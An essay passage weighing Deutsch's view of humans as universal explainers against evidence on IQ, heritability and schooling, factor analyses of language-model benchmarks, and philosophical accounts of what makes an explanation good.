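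Spearman later thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. But his contemporary Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without any general element. Suppose a mind contains 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis would find a general factor with a loading of 0.71 on every test, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5, even though this mind has no general ability. Correlations might also arise because abilities help each other grow, as when a large vocabulary makes reading easier and reading enlarges the vocabulary. The correlations therefore fit Pinker's view of the mind as a set of mechanisms just as well as the idea of a single power.

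Larger sets of tests showed that some pairs of tests correlate more closely than their loadings on *g* predict. To account for this, psychologists added narrower factors, such as reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, memory and speed. The most widely used model today, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, has roughly ten such factors, called broad abilities, usually with *g* above them.

A factor score only gives a person's standing among those who took the tests. If everyone's vocabulary doubled, nobody's standing would change. So we can't infer from the existence of *g* how much room there is above the best human scores, any more than we can infer from the spread of human heights that someone could be a kilometre tall. For the same reason, an ability that everyone had to the same degree would not affect the correlations, because factor analysis works on differences between people.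 Deutsch's universal capacity could therefore exist without being detectable in IQ data. To refute it, one would have to find healthy people who cannot come to understand something that others understand, however long they try and however much they want to.

### Patel's objection and Deutsch's reply

Patel thinks such people are common. In their January 2022 interview, he asked Deutsch whether the village idiot could create the theory of quantum computing if he wanted to. Patel cited the National Adult Literacy Survey, in which, he said, 21 to 24% of Americans were at the lowest level and could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. If these people can't explain quantum computing, he argued, the theory of universal explainers fails. The summary of "Contra David Deutsch on AI", his essay from the same month, makes the broader claim that the theory can't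 explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid.

Deutsch answered by distinguishing hardware, which is the brain's speed and memory and any damage to it, from software, which is the knowledge and ways of thinking that run on it. He granted that brain damage can leave a person unable to do what an ape can do. But if the failures affect 24% of the population, he said, the cause is "definitely not hardware". He compared the people in the survey to his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate to a very alien place, and they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. In Deutsch's view, someone who thinks in terms of pride and fear instead of logic could learn to understand quantum computing, but they would have to learn much more than a language first.

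Deutsch gave no reason why a common limitation can't be in the hardware. Short sight is at least as common among adults, and it is a defect of the eye. His argument that people have memory to spare applies only to long-term storage. He pointed out that he wasn't using his knowledge of the piano or of driving while he talked to Patel, and he guessed that even an ape's brain might have room for a human mind. But most people can keep only a few items in mind at once, and those who can keep more tend to do better on tests of reasoning, so ordinary thinking runs into at least one hardware limit. Deutsch can reply that paper extends this kind of memory too, but people would still differ in how much paper and time they need.

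Patel found it mysterious that people who only lacked interest would also take lower-paid jobs and do badly on IQ tests, exactly as people with less cognitive power would. Deutsch said calling some jobs "cognitively demanding" assumes the conclusion, because it treats a choice as something hardware forces on a person. In a culture where most good jobs required Mandarin, Hall would "choose" the low-level ones.

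Patel also cited identical twins adopted at birth by different families, whose IQs correlate at 0.8. He thought a shared brain design would explain this easily, but he didn't see how shared software could. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that twin researchers control for only a few of the things that might matter. He suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might unknowingly respond to some aspect of the child's appearance. Identical twins would share that trait, so adults would treat them alike even in separate homes. Patel objected that this requires a trait that parents reliably respond to but no researcher has identified. Deutsch answered that parents have a huge amount of information about their children and don't know what most of it is.

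Deutsch is right that the twin correlation doesn't identify a mechanism. But an unknown trait with an unknown effect could account for almost any result, and he rejects theories of that kind elsewhere. He made a stronger point when he conceded in passing that software can be genetic too, which he said means only that "it's there at the beginning", not that nobody can change it. If so, he can accept that genes influence IQ as long as he denies that their influence limits what a person could learn.

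### Pinker on heritability

Pinker defended the twin research when Walker raised it with him and Deutsch. He explained that heritability is the share of the variation within a sample of people that is associated with their genetic differences, so it makes no sense to ask how heritable one person's intelligence is. Researchers can estimate it by comparing identical with fraternal twins, testing twins who grew up apart, comparing adoptive with biological siblings, or looking for genetic variants associated with a trait.

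Researchers can estimate the heritability of IQ by comparing identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If home environments are equally similar for both kinds of twins, the gap between their IQ correlations reflects the other half of the genes, and doubling it gives the heritability. In 1981 Thomas Bouchard and Matthew McGue pooled earlier studies and found that, among twins raised together, the average correlation was 0.86 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins. Twice the difference is 0.52, so by this estimate about half of the variance in IQ is associated with genetic differences.

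Pinker conceded that heritability is a correlation, and that genes might act through the body or appearance, as Deutsch had suggested. Genes might also lead people to choose different surroundings. A child who finds reading easy spends more time in libraries and stays at school longer, both of which raise the child's scores. Pinker thinks this may be why the heritability of intelligence increases with age, as people get more freedom to choose where they spend their time.

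Deutsch argued that the debate over genes and environment leaves out the main cause of behaviour, creativity. His example was the tennis player Michael Chang, who was much shorter than most of his rivals. Deutsch speculated that Chang had made up for his height by thinking harder about tennis, and so became better than players with more suitable bodies. Pinker offered a finding that might fit this view. Identical twins raised together correlate at only about 0.5 on many traits, though they share genes, parents and the books in their home. He suggested that random events in brain development account for some of their differences, and that small differences might grow as two people think a problem through. Deutsch accepted the description but preferred to explain such differences by what people decide, such as one twin coming to care more about autonomy than praise.

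This remainder could partly reflect creativity, but it isn't evidence of it, because it also includes the effects of accidents, illness and test errors. It is also larger for personality than for IQ. In the 1981 figures, the IQs of identical twins raised in the same home correlate almost as closely as two test results from one person.

### Patel's figures

The literacy survey supports Patel less than he thought. The US Department of Education interviewed about 26,000 adults in 1992, and 21 to 23% of them performed at the lowest of five levels. Many of those adults could still do tasks at that level, such as finding the expiry date on a licence or totalling a deposit slip. About a quarter were immigrants who may still have been learning English, and around 60% had not finished high school. About a quarter had a physical or mental condition that limited what they could do, and Deutsch also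 expects to find hardware problems in this group. A more recent OECD survey, whose levels differ somewhat, put 19% of American adults at its lowest levels of literacy in 2017 and 28% in 2023. Changes in who took part may explain some of that increase, but six years is too short for genetic change to explain the rest.

Patel's figure for twins is near the top of the range. In the best-known study, published by Bouchard and colleagues in 1990, the scores of 48 pairs of identical twins raised in separate homes correlated at 0.69 on the standard adult IQ test and at up to 0.78 on other measures. Patel said that testing the same person on different days would give a correlation of 0.8, but for a full IQ test it is about 0.9. Such twins are rare, and adoption agencies rarely place children in very poor or chaotic homes, so the studies cover a narrow range of environments. Jared Horvath and Katie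 Fabricant reanalysed the published pairs in 2025 and found that twins with very different schooling differed more in IQ than twins with similar schooling, although few pairs had very different schooling.

Adoption studies show that both genes and upbringing affect IQ. In a 2015 study, Kenneth Kendler and colleagues compared 436 pairs of Swedish brothers. One brother in each pair had grown up with the biological parents and the other with adoptive parents, who were usually better educated. At about 18, the adopted brothers scored 4.4 IQ points higher on average. But in a 2021 study, Emily Willoughby and colleagues tested the children of adoptive and biological families as adults, at an average age of about 30. They found that the adoptive parents' IQ had almost no remaining effect on their children's IQ, and they estimated heritability at 0.42.

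Genome studies address part of Deutsch's complaint about correlation. In 2018, Jeanne Savage and colleagues searched the DNA of about 270,000 people for variants correlated with test scores, and the resulting genetic score predicted at most about 5% of the differences in intelligence. Some of that predictive power comes from family environment, because parents who pass on certain variants may also provide certain homes. Researchers can remove this effect by comparing siblings, since each child inherits a random selection of each parent's variants. Laurence Howe and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that the estimated genetic effects on cognitive ability became smaller but did not disappear. The remaining effect is causal, because this inheritance is almost like random assignment in an experiment. The comparison doesn't show how the genes act, so Deutsch can still suppose that they work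 through appearance or interest.

Patel also mentioned a correlation of about 0.3 between skull size and IQ. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled studies that measured brain volume with scanners and found an average correlation with IQ of 0.24. Squaring this means that about 6% of the variance in IQ is associated with brain volume.

The studies make it hard to maintain that genes play no part in IQ differences between people. They provide little evidence about what anyone could learn. Height is about 80% heritable in rich countries, yet South Korean women became about 20 centimetres taller, on average, over the twentieth century. High heritability describes the causes of differences under present conditions, which people may change.

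### The effect of schooling

School is the best-studied influence on IQ that people can change. Children who stay in school longer have higher IQs, but this alone is weak evidence that school raises IQ, because children who do well have more reason to stay. Laws that forced whole age groups to stay longer provide better evidence. Norway lengthened compulsory schooling in different towns at different times during the 1950s and 1960s, so Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway could compare men whose schooling depended on where and when they were born. They found in 2012 that an additional year of school raised IQ at age 19 by about 3.7 points.

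Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets in 2018, covering more than 600,000 people, and concluded that each year of education adds between one and five IQ points. Studies of changes in compulsory schooling laws found an average gain of about two points per year. The gains were still detectable in old age.

These results support Deutsch's claim that IQ depends partly on acquired knowledge. He described it to Patel as the ability to function at a high level in the intellectual culture of our civilisation, so years of schooling in that culture should raise it. Because many of the adults at the bottom of the literacy survey had left school early, the results also show that these adults were not at a fixed limit.

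But people with the same schooling differ widely. About a third of the population scores more than 15 points above or below the average, and no one has shown that a few more years at school would close gaps of that size. Education may also raise scores without raising *g*. In 2015 Ritchie and colleagues studied a group of Scots who had taken the same test at 11 and took other tests at about 70. The results fitted best if schooling had improved particular skills, such as arithmetic or vocabulary. Deutsch might welcome this, since particular skills are what he means by software, but it doesn't explain the differences that remain despite schooling.

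### Whether universal explainers are equally intelligent

Critical rationalists, who follow Karl Popper's philosophy of knowledge, disagree about what universality implies for IQ. *Episode 53* of *The Theory of Anything*, a podcast that Bruce Nielson hosts with Peter Johansen, compares Patel's essay with a tweet by Hall. Hall holds that universality makes everyone equally intelligent, meaning that they have an equal capacity to learn, and that people differ only in how much they care about the knowledge that society currently values. Nielson questions whether this follows, and asks whether an experiment in which some people learned faster than others would refute universality or only Hall's conclusion. In *Episode 54* he first criticises Patel's own theory, "Hardware+Scaling", which attributes differences in intelligence to the hardware and how much of it there is. Patel had already admitted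 that this theory has problems. Nielson then makes the best case he can for Hall's view.

If universal explainers can differ in speed, as universal computers do, Nielson's question has a fairly clear answer, because a slow learner could still reach every idea a fast one can. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) makes this point against Deutsch and says he confuses what a system could do in principle with how well it performs. That criticism fits Hall better. Deutsch says that anyone without serious brain damage could learn quantum computing. This is a claim about what people are able to learn, and he has never said that everyone would take equally long.

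Patel's evidence is therefore much stronger against equal intelligence than against universality. Timed tests measure what people can do now, at a certain speed. Testing Deutsch's view would require following people with low scores who badly wanted to learn a hard subject, giving them good teachers and as many years as they liked, and seeing whether some still failed. Nobody has done this, and it would be hard to do because Deutsch could attribute any failure to a lack of interest or to ideas that interfered with learning. That protects his view from refutation, but it also means the successes and failures of ordinary education offer it little support.

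### A general factor in language models

Researchers can apply factor analysis to language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of scored problems, as a mental test. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this for 591 models and 12 tests. All the tests correlated positively, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% typical of people. They did not call the factor artificial general intelligence. The benchmarks resembled one another more than the parts of an IQ test do, which may have inflated the result, and a general intelligence should also be able to solve spatial problems.

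An earlier analysis of 29 models found less unity, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The models' scores correlated at 0.56 on average, and the analysis needed separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights in a model.

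Studies from 2026 report a stronger general factor:

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different tests and somewhat different methods. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that all ten of its benchmarks had loadings above 0.76. It interprets this as strong evidence of a general capability, and also as a fault in current testing, since many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing. The five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cover school and university knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A second component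 accounted for another 7% of the variance and separated models that were relatively good at programming and easy arithmetic from those relatively good at hard mathematics and science.

A general factor of 90% is less impressive than it sounds. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. This is why IQ tests compare people of the same age. A sample of language models usually mixes small, old models with large, new ones, which were trained with far more text and computing power and do better at nearly everything. Many models in large collections are also variants of a few originals, so 591 models provide far fewer than 591 independent cases.

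The cause of *g* in people is unknown. In language models, one common cause is clear: developers decide how much training each model gets, and more training raises most scores together. A single change can therefore improve performance at law exams, programming and chemistry at once. This would be unexpected on Pinker's view, under which gains should come where the design suits the task. But the factor doesn't show that a model uses one general method for all these tasks. If networks learned thousands of separate tricks from their training, and larger networks learned more of them, the same correlations would appear, just as they do with Thomson's small abilities.

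### One index or ten abilities

The research organisation Epoch AI turns this common variation into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It can't simply average scores, because GPT-4 never took most of the newest tests and developers no longer bother to run new models on the oldest ones. Epoch instead assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

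expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%, a model one unit above it 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that fit all the known scores best. Two models that never took the same test can then appear on one scale, as long as other models took tests in common with both.

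Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-4, from March 2023, has 125.8 points, and GPT-6 Astra, which led in September 2026, has 167. The difference of about 41 points is twice the difference between the two reference models. Calling Astra a third more capable than GPT-4 would be meaningless, because Epoch could have put the zero anywhere.

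The index has no upper limit because of how its formula is defined, which isn't evidence about minds. Once a model gets everything right, its scores show only that its capability is well above the difficulty of the tests, and finding out how far above requires harder tests. The formula also assumes that capability has one dimension. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch looked at what was left after removing the general component and found a pattern he called "Claudiness", after the models that showed it most. Those models were relatively good at working through long tasks with software tools and relatively weak at vision and mathematics, so two models can have the same index and be useful for different things.

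*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities separately, using a list based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. The abilities, which each count for 10% of the total, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%.

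GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Like GPT-4, it got zero for storing long-term memories. It could use what was in the current conversation, but it did not keep learning across conversations the way an employee learns a job. Developers can hide this gap by giving a model a great deal of text at once or letting it search its own notes, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as substitutes for the missing ability. They also warn against relying on the total score, because a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would be like a person with amnesia.

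GPT-5 is no longer among the leading models, so its total is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. But its profile shows why a general factor among models doesn't make them generally intelligent. If every model scores zero on an ability, that ability doesn't contribute to the differences between them and so has no effect on the correlations. The factor can therefore account for 90% of the variance even though every model lacks the ability. Hendrycks and colleagues found the gap only because they started from a list of human abilities instead of the benchmarks that developers already used. Their list depends on what psychologists have found worth testing in people. It has an entry for solving unfamiliar puzzles, but none for noticing a problem that nobody has posed and inventing an explanation that solves it.

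## What an explanation is

Deutsch's case against treating intelligence as a quantity depends on what he means by an explanation. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, Deutsch (2015) defines a scientific explanation as a statement of what exists, how it behaves, and how that accounts for the facts in question. For example, the sky looks blue because air scatters light of some energies more than light of others. Explanations usually account for what people can see by describing something they can't, such as this scattering.

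A description, a prediction or a rule of thumb can be correct without explaining anything. "January is colder than July in Oxford" describes the climate. A calendar that marks the cold months predicts next winter quite well. "Plant beans after the last frost" is a good rule even for a gardener who doesn't know why frosts end. In *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, Elton (2020) imagines someone who knows nothing about the body and treats illnesses from a list, which works only for the illnesses on it: aspirin for a headache, then ibuprofen if that fails. Elton contrasts following such rules with answering questions about things nobody has tried, such as what would happen if you diluted hot sauce tenfold, ten times over. Anyone who thinks the heat comes from a substance in the sauce can work out that one part in ten billion would remain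 and the result would taste like water.

### The seasons

Deutsch's main example, in his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*, is a Greek myth about winter. Hades kidnaps Persephone, the goddess of spring, and frees her on condition that she returns regularly. Each year magic compels her to go back, and her mother Demeter, the goddess of the earth, is so sad that she makes the world cold and barren. The myth is an explanation by Deutsch's definition because it describes how unseen things bring about winter. It is also testable, because if Demeter's sadness causes winter, winter should come everywhere at once. A visit to Australia would have refuted the myth.

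Deutsch objects that the myth's details are connected to the seasons only through the story itself, so he can replace them at will. In one alternative, Persephone escaped and comes back every spring to take revenge by cooling the underworld, which drives its heat up to the surface and makes summer. This version accounts for the same winters and is just as testable, yet it contradicts much of the original. Learning that Australia's seasons are reversed wouldn't have forced the Greeks to abandon their myth either, because they could have added that Demeter banishes the heat around her to the other hemisphere.

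The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis leans 23.4° from the perpendicular to its orbit and keeps pointing in the same direction all year, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. Slanting sunlight spreads over more ground. When the Sun is at height *h* above the horizon, level ground gets sin *h* times as much light as it would from a Sun directly overhead, if we ignore the air. In late June the noon Sun is overhead at 23.4° north, and in late December at 23.4° south. Its height anywhere else is 90° minus the distance in latitude from that line:

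| Latitude | Noon Sun in June | Noon Sun in December |
|---|---|---|
| 70° north | 43.4° (69% of full light) | Below the horizon |
| 50° north | 63.4° (89%) | 16.6° (29%) |
| Equator | 66.6° (92%) | 66.6° (92%) |
| 50° south | 16.6° (29%) | 63.4° (89%) |

The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons, and nobody can adjust it to suit the weather because it can be measured independently. An observer at 50° north can find it by halving the difference between the noon sun's height at the summer solstice, 63.4°, and at the winter solstice, 16.6°. If both hemispheres had winter at the same time, no small change to the tilt could account for it. Deutsch calls an explanation like this hard to vary, meaning that if people changed its details, it would no longer account for the facts.

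Deutsch says an explanation has reach when it can solve problems beyond the one it was made to solve. According to *The Beginning of Infinity*, astronomers first proposed the tilt of the Earth's axis to account for the Sun's changing height over the year. With a little knowledge of heat, the tilt also explained the seasons, and without further change it explained why the hemispheres have opposite seasons, why the tropics lack them, and why the summer Sun shines at midnight near the poles. The same explanation works on other planets. Mars, with a tilt of 25°, has marked seasons, and Jupiter, with a tilt of 3°, has hardly any. As Elton reads him, Deutsch thinks that explanations have reach because they are hard to vary. A Greek could have kept Demeter's sadness as the explanation of winter in Greece and told another story about Australia, but the Earth's tilt has to affect both hemispheres.

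### The oracle

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist gives us an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. Instrumentalists, who think the purpose of a scientific theory is to make predictions, should then have no further use for theories. If engineers used the oracle to build a spaceship, it could predict from a design and a flight plan that the ship would explode on take-off, but it couldn't produce the design or show them how to prevent the explosion. They would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work, think of a change, and consult the oracle again. So the oracle would replace laboratories, but scientists would still need theories. Deutsch points out that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives us the result of any experiment we manage to carry out.

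Deutsch's argument assumes that people ask the oracle questions one at a time. A computer could instead send it a trillion random variations on a spaceship design, keep the best and vary it again, and so improve the design much as evolution improved wings. Deutsch would probably reply, as he does about evolution, that small changes can't get past useless intermediate versions. In 2023 he told Naval that bombardier beetles could evolve to squirt boiling water at their enemies because cold or warm water is already some use, but that no species has evolved to make campfires because half a campfire is no use. Blind search with an oracle would likewise stop wherever every small change made the ship worse.

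One could also ask the oracle what a team of engineers would write after twenty years of work on the problem, and read the explanation in the predicted report. The oracle would then provide an explanation, although Deutsch describes it as having none to give. He could reply that the explanation would still be the engineers' work, which the oracle only predicted. Even so, an oracle that perfectly predicted everything, including people, would give us access to explanations, so the thought experiment works best when the predictions are about things other than people who produce explanations.

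### Dependence on background knowledge

Deutsch's definition of explanation covers both good and bad explanations, and he uses being hard to vary to identify the good ones. *The nature and norms of scientific explanation*, by Peña and Wright, likewise separates the debate about what explanations are from the debate about what makes them good. This distinction partly answers *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, which argues that defining explanation as "hard to vary" is circular because one can't tell whether a change would ruin an explanation without already knowing what explaining is. Deutsch defines explanation separately, but the charge does apply to the words "accounts for", which he uses in both the definition and the test and leaves to the reader's judgement.

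The essay also argues that "hard to vary" only means "I can't see how to change it without breaking it", which is a fact about the critic's imagination. Deutsch concedes much of this in his 2015 paper, where he writes that the truth of an explanation never changes, but its quality depends on what else people know at the time. A Greek who had never noticed that slanting light gives less heat could easily have varied the tilt theory, for instance by making the hemisphere that leans away from the Sun the warm one. Knowledge about heat that has nothing to do with seasons rules out this change.

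Dependence on background knowledge doesn't make the judgement a matter of taste. Anyone can refute the claim that an explanation is hard to vary by producing a good variant, as Deutsch did with Persephone's revenge. Nobody can prove that no good variant exists, so the claim remains provisional, as Deutsch would say all claims do. The physicist Sean Carroll disagrees with him about how evidence bears on theories. In *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, Carroll finds the notion of a best explanation "a little bit fuzzy" but recognises it in how science progresses. That seems fair, since the standard works well for clear cases such as the seasons but gives little guidance when two good theories compete.

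### Good explanations that are false

Newton's theory of gravity was very hard to vary, but it was false. By the late nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than the theory predicted. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which would have accounted for Mercury's orbit. Within ten years, better calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled out even this tiny change. Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915.

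Deutsch accepts cases like this. He says that a good explanation may be less true than a bad one, and that we should expect even our best theories to be false, since general relativity and quantum theory contradict each other. He also thinks that a result that conflicts with a theory can't refute it until somebody has a good rival explanation. When neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light in 2011, nobody found a good explanation that involved new physics, and the cause turned out to be a badly attached optical cable. He thinks we look for flaws in our explanations in the hope that removing the apparent ones will remove real ones.

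*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) counts being hard to vary among the virtues that reliably indicate truth. Newton's case suggests only that being hard to vary helps expose an explanation's errors. Astronomers could see that something was wrong with his law because it could not easily be adjusted to fit the facts about Mercury, whereas a believer in Demeter could have adjusted the myth to fit any observation.

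### Attempts to measure it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi study explanations of how neural networks work inside, and they want a standard that doesn't depend on the judge. They give an explanation *E* the score

log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*),

where *P*(data | *E*) is the probability of the observations if *E* is true, and *k*(*E*) measures its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum, so that no small edit would raise the score. Suppose that a theory takes 20 bits to state and gives the data a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. With logarithms to base 2, it scores −30. An extra assumption that costs 5 bits and raises the probability to 2⁻⁷ would lower the score to −32, so it isn't worth adding.

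Even with the formula, somebody has to decide which edits change an explanation. Replacing Demeter with another goddess leaves the myth's score unchanged, so the myth could also be at a maximum, tied with all its neighbouring variants. One could require every edit to lower the score, but that would disqualify the tilt theory too, since rewording it leaves its score unchanged. Elton makes the same point more generally. Enough additions and deletions can turn any explanation into any other, so the notion makes sense only within a restricted class of variants.

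An explanation can be simple, in the sense of brief, and still be easy to vary. In an online discussion of the talk, one reader complained that by "hard to vary" Deutsch only meant "lacking unnecessary details". Another replied that "Everyone just acts in his own interest" has no unnecessary details but is still a bad explanation, because one can stretch it to fit whatever people do. Deutsch gives "Demeter did it" as a similar example in his book. It is less clear that such explanations would also count as simple on a measure like Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, which also takes into account how strongly a theory predicts particular data.

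Elton distinguishes two kinds of variability. Internal variability is how far one can change a model without changing its predictions. Machine learning researchers call the set of equally accurate models the Rashomon set. The versions of the myth with Persephone's marriage contract and with her revenge would both belong to it. External variability is how much one must change a model to fit new data, which Elton would measure by the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into an accurate new one. The myth needs an extra clause to fit Australia's real seasons, while the tilt theory already fits them. But if Australia had winter at the same time as Europe, the tilt theory would have to be replaced and the myth could stay as it is. External variability measured on real data is therefore closer to reach than to being hard to vary. Elton knows of no easy way to compute the size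 of the Rashomon set, and external variability, like the Legg–Hutter score, is uncomputable.

*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) measures a related property in neural networks. It gives the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with the solutions marked in red arrows and the other with them written in by hand. A learner could solve every puzzle by following the arrows and notes, but that wouldn't help with a third book, whereas learning chess would. To detect whether a network has learned a separate shortcut for each source of data, the paper takes all the nearby settings of the network that do about equally well on one source and finds the largest change in error when those settings are tested on another. The researchers also altered the training so that a weight changed only when enough of the sources would move it in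 the same direction. Networks trained this way didn't memorise pictures with random labels, and they did better on unseen levels of a video game.

For the seasons, the two sources would be the northern and southern hemispheres, and a separate myth for each would be patchwork. But a network could pass this test by predicting temperatures correctly in both, without representing the Earth's axis. Elton explicitly treats explanations and predictive models as one class, because both turn observations into predictions. This makes variability easier to define, but it removes the distinction Deutsch cares about most, between the oracle and a theory.

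### Intervention, unification and compression

Other philosophers have tried to define explanation without relying on the words "accounts for". James Woodward holds that to explain something is to know how it would have differed if other things had been different. These changes must be interventions, which alter one thing without affecting the outcome by some other route. Setting the Earth's axis upright would almost eliminate the seasons, and tilting it to 45° would put the midsummer Sun directly over Minneapolis. Changing the calendar would not affect the weather. Woodward's account also captures the direction of explanation. The tilt can be calculated from the Sun's height as easily as the height from the tilt, but the tilt explains the height because changing the tilt would change the Sun's height. Making the Sun look lower with a mirror wouldn't move the Earth.

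Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, criticises this account over the choice of variables. Many of the best explanations mention only large-scale features, such as a criminal's anger or a rise in interest rates. A complete list of the air molecules over Oxford and their movements would answer far more questions about interventions on the January weather than the Earth's tilt does, but few people would call it a better explanation of winter. The oracle is also a problem for the account, since it could predict the result of any intervention described to it. A defender of Woodward could reply that billions of separate answers don't amount to knowing how the seasons depend on the tilt. But if the general relation is what explains, the account needs a standard, perhaps Deutsch's, for judging which general relations are good.

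A second tradition, which began with Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher in the 1970s and 1980s, identifies explanation with unification, or deriving many facts from few assumptions. The tilt unifies the Sun's height, the length of the day, the seasons in both hemispheres and the midnight Sun. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure how well an explanation ties observations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ together by

log [*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *E*) ÷ (*P*(*x*₁ | *E*) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | *E*))].

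Suppose someone knows that the Earth's axis leans, but not which way it leans in January. Cold weather in Oxford then has a probability of ½, as does warm weather in Sydney. Either lean gives the two cities opposite seasons, so the probability of both together is also ½. That is twice the ¼ expected for unrelated events, so the tilt theory scores one bit. Separate myths for the two cities would score zero. The weakness of unification as a criterion is that "the gods will everything that happens" also derives every fact from one assumption. Kitcher excluded such cases by requiring the pattern of argument to place strict limits on what it allows, which is close to requiring that it be hard to vary.

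On the compression view, an explanation lets us store the same observations in less space. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt this view from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, and say that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. Fifty years of daily temperatures from a thousand weather stations come to about 18 million numbers. A program that knew the tilt of the Earth's axis, the date and each station's latitude could reproduce the general pattern and would need to store only the departures from it. But a program that fitted a yearly wave to each station's record, with the wave inverted for southern stations, would also save a lot of space, and it would only describe the seasons. A commenter on *Deutsch and Yudkowsky on scientific explanation* raises this objection to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs.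 Those programs output predictions, and nothing requires them to contain an explanation. Whether explanations can be learned from data depends partly on whether the shortest program for a large and varied enough body of data would have to contain one.

### Better explanations and better explainers

On all these accounts, some explanations can be better than others. One may answer more questions about interventions, unify more facts, compress more data or be harder to vary. One might naturally infer that some minds are better at producing explanations than others, and that machines could be better still.

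Deutsch rejects the inference because he thinks there is no higher level beyond the threshold people have crossed. He told Naval that "once it can do the basic thing, it can do everything," referring to an AGI's ability to examine possibilities that nobody foresaw. A universal computer can run bad programs as well as good ones, and nobody infers from this that its universality comes in degrees. A better argument, from history, is that the people who believed in Demeter had brains of essentially the same design as the people who later worked out why stars shine. If so, the same capacity produced both explanations, and what improved was people's knowledge and habits of criticism.

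Someone who thinks the capacity comes in degrees can accept that history and still argue that good explanations are hard to find because a theory that is hard to vary must satisfy many constraints at once. A mind that could consider four hundred constraints together might find in an afternoon an explanation that a mind limited to four would miss for centuries. Deutsch would call this a difference in memory and speed, but his opponent would answer that the capacity is for finding explanations, so a mind that finds far better ones has more of it.

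This disagreement is partly about the word "capacity" and partly about what kinds of mind can exist. If the capacity comes in parts, a system could create good new explanations of machines but never of living things, however much time and memory it had. Deutsch's view rules out such a system, so his sharp category of universal explainers does change a prediction about what a system will do, although *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense* claims it changes none. The quality of particular explanations can't show whether he is right, because a mind with no limits and a mind with very distant ones could both have produced the theory of the tilted axis.

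## Whether explanations can be learned from data

Language models have taken in a great many explanations from their training text, including the explanation of the seasons. Critical rationalists doubt that such a system could create an explanation that nobody had written down. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Observations don't contain explanations, and no method derives explanations from them.
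2. New explanations arise only when someone guesses them and then finds and removes errors.
3. Machine learning fits patterns to data, or to an objective that people have fixed.
4. Therefore machine learning doesn't create explanations.

The conclusion follows only if fitting patterns can never amount to making guesses and removing the errors in them. Popper's followers have argued that observations can't yield theories. Their opponents mostly reply that some machines do make guesses and remove errors.

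### Popper's case against induction

In 1748 the philosopher David Hume asked what reasoning leads from the fact that bread nourished him yesterday to the conclusion that it will nourish him tomorrow. He accepted that everyone expects it to, but admitted that he couldn't find any reasoning that leads there. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) quotes the passage at length. One could add the premise that the future resembles the past, but the only evidence for that premise is that the future has resembled the past so far, so using it would be circular.

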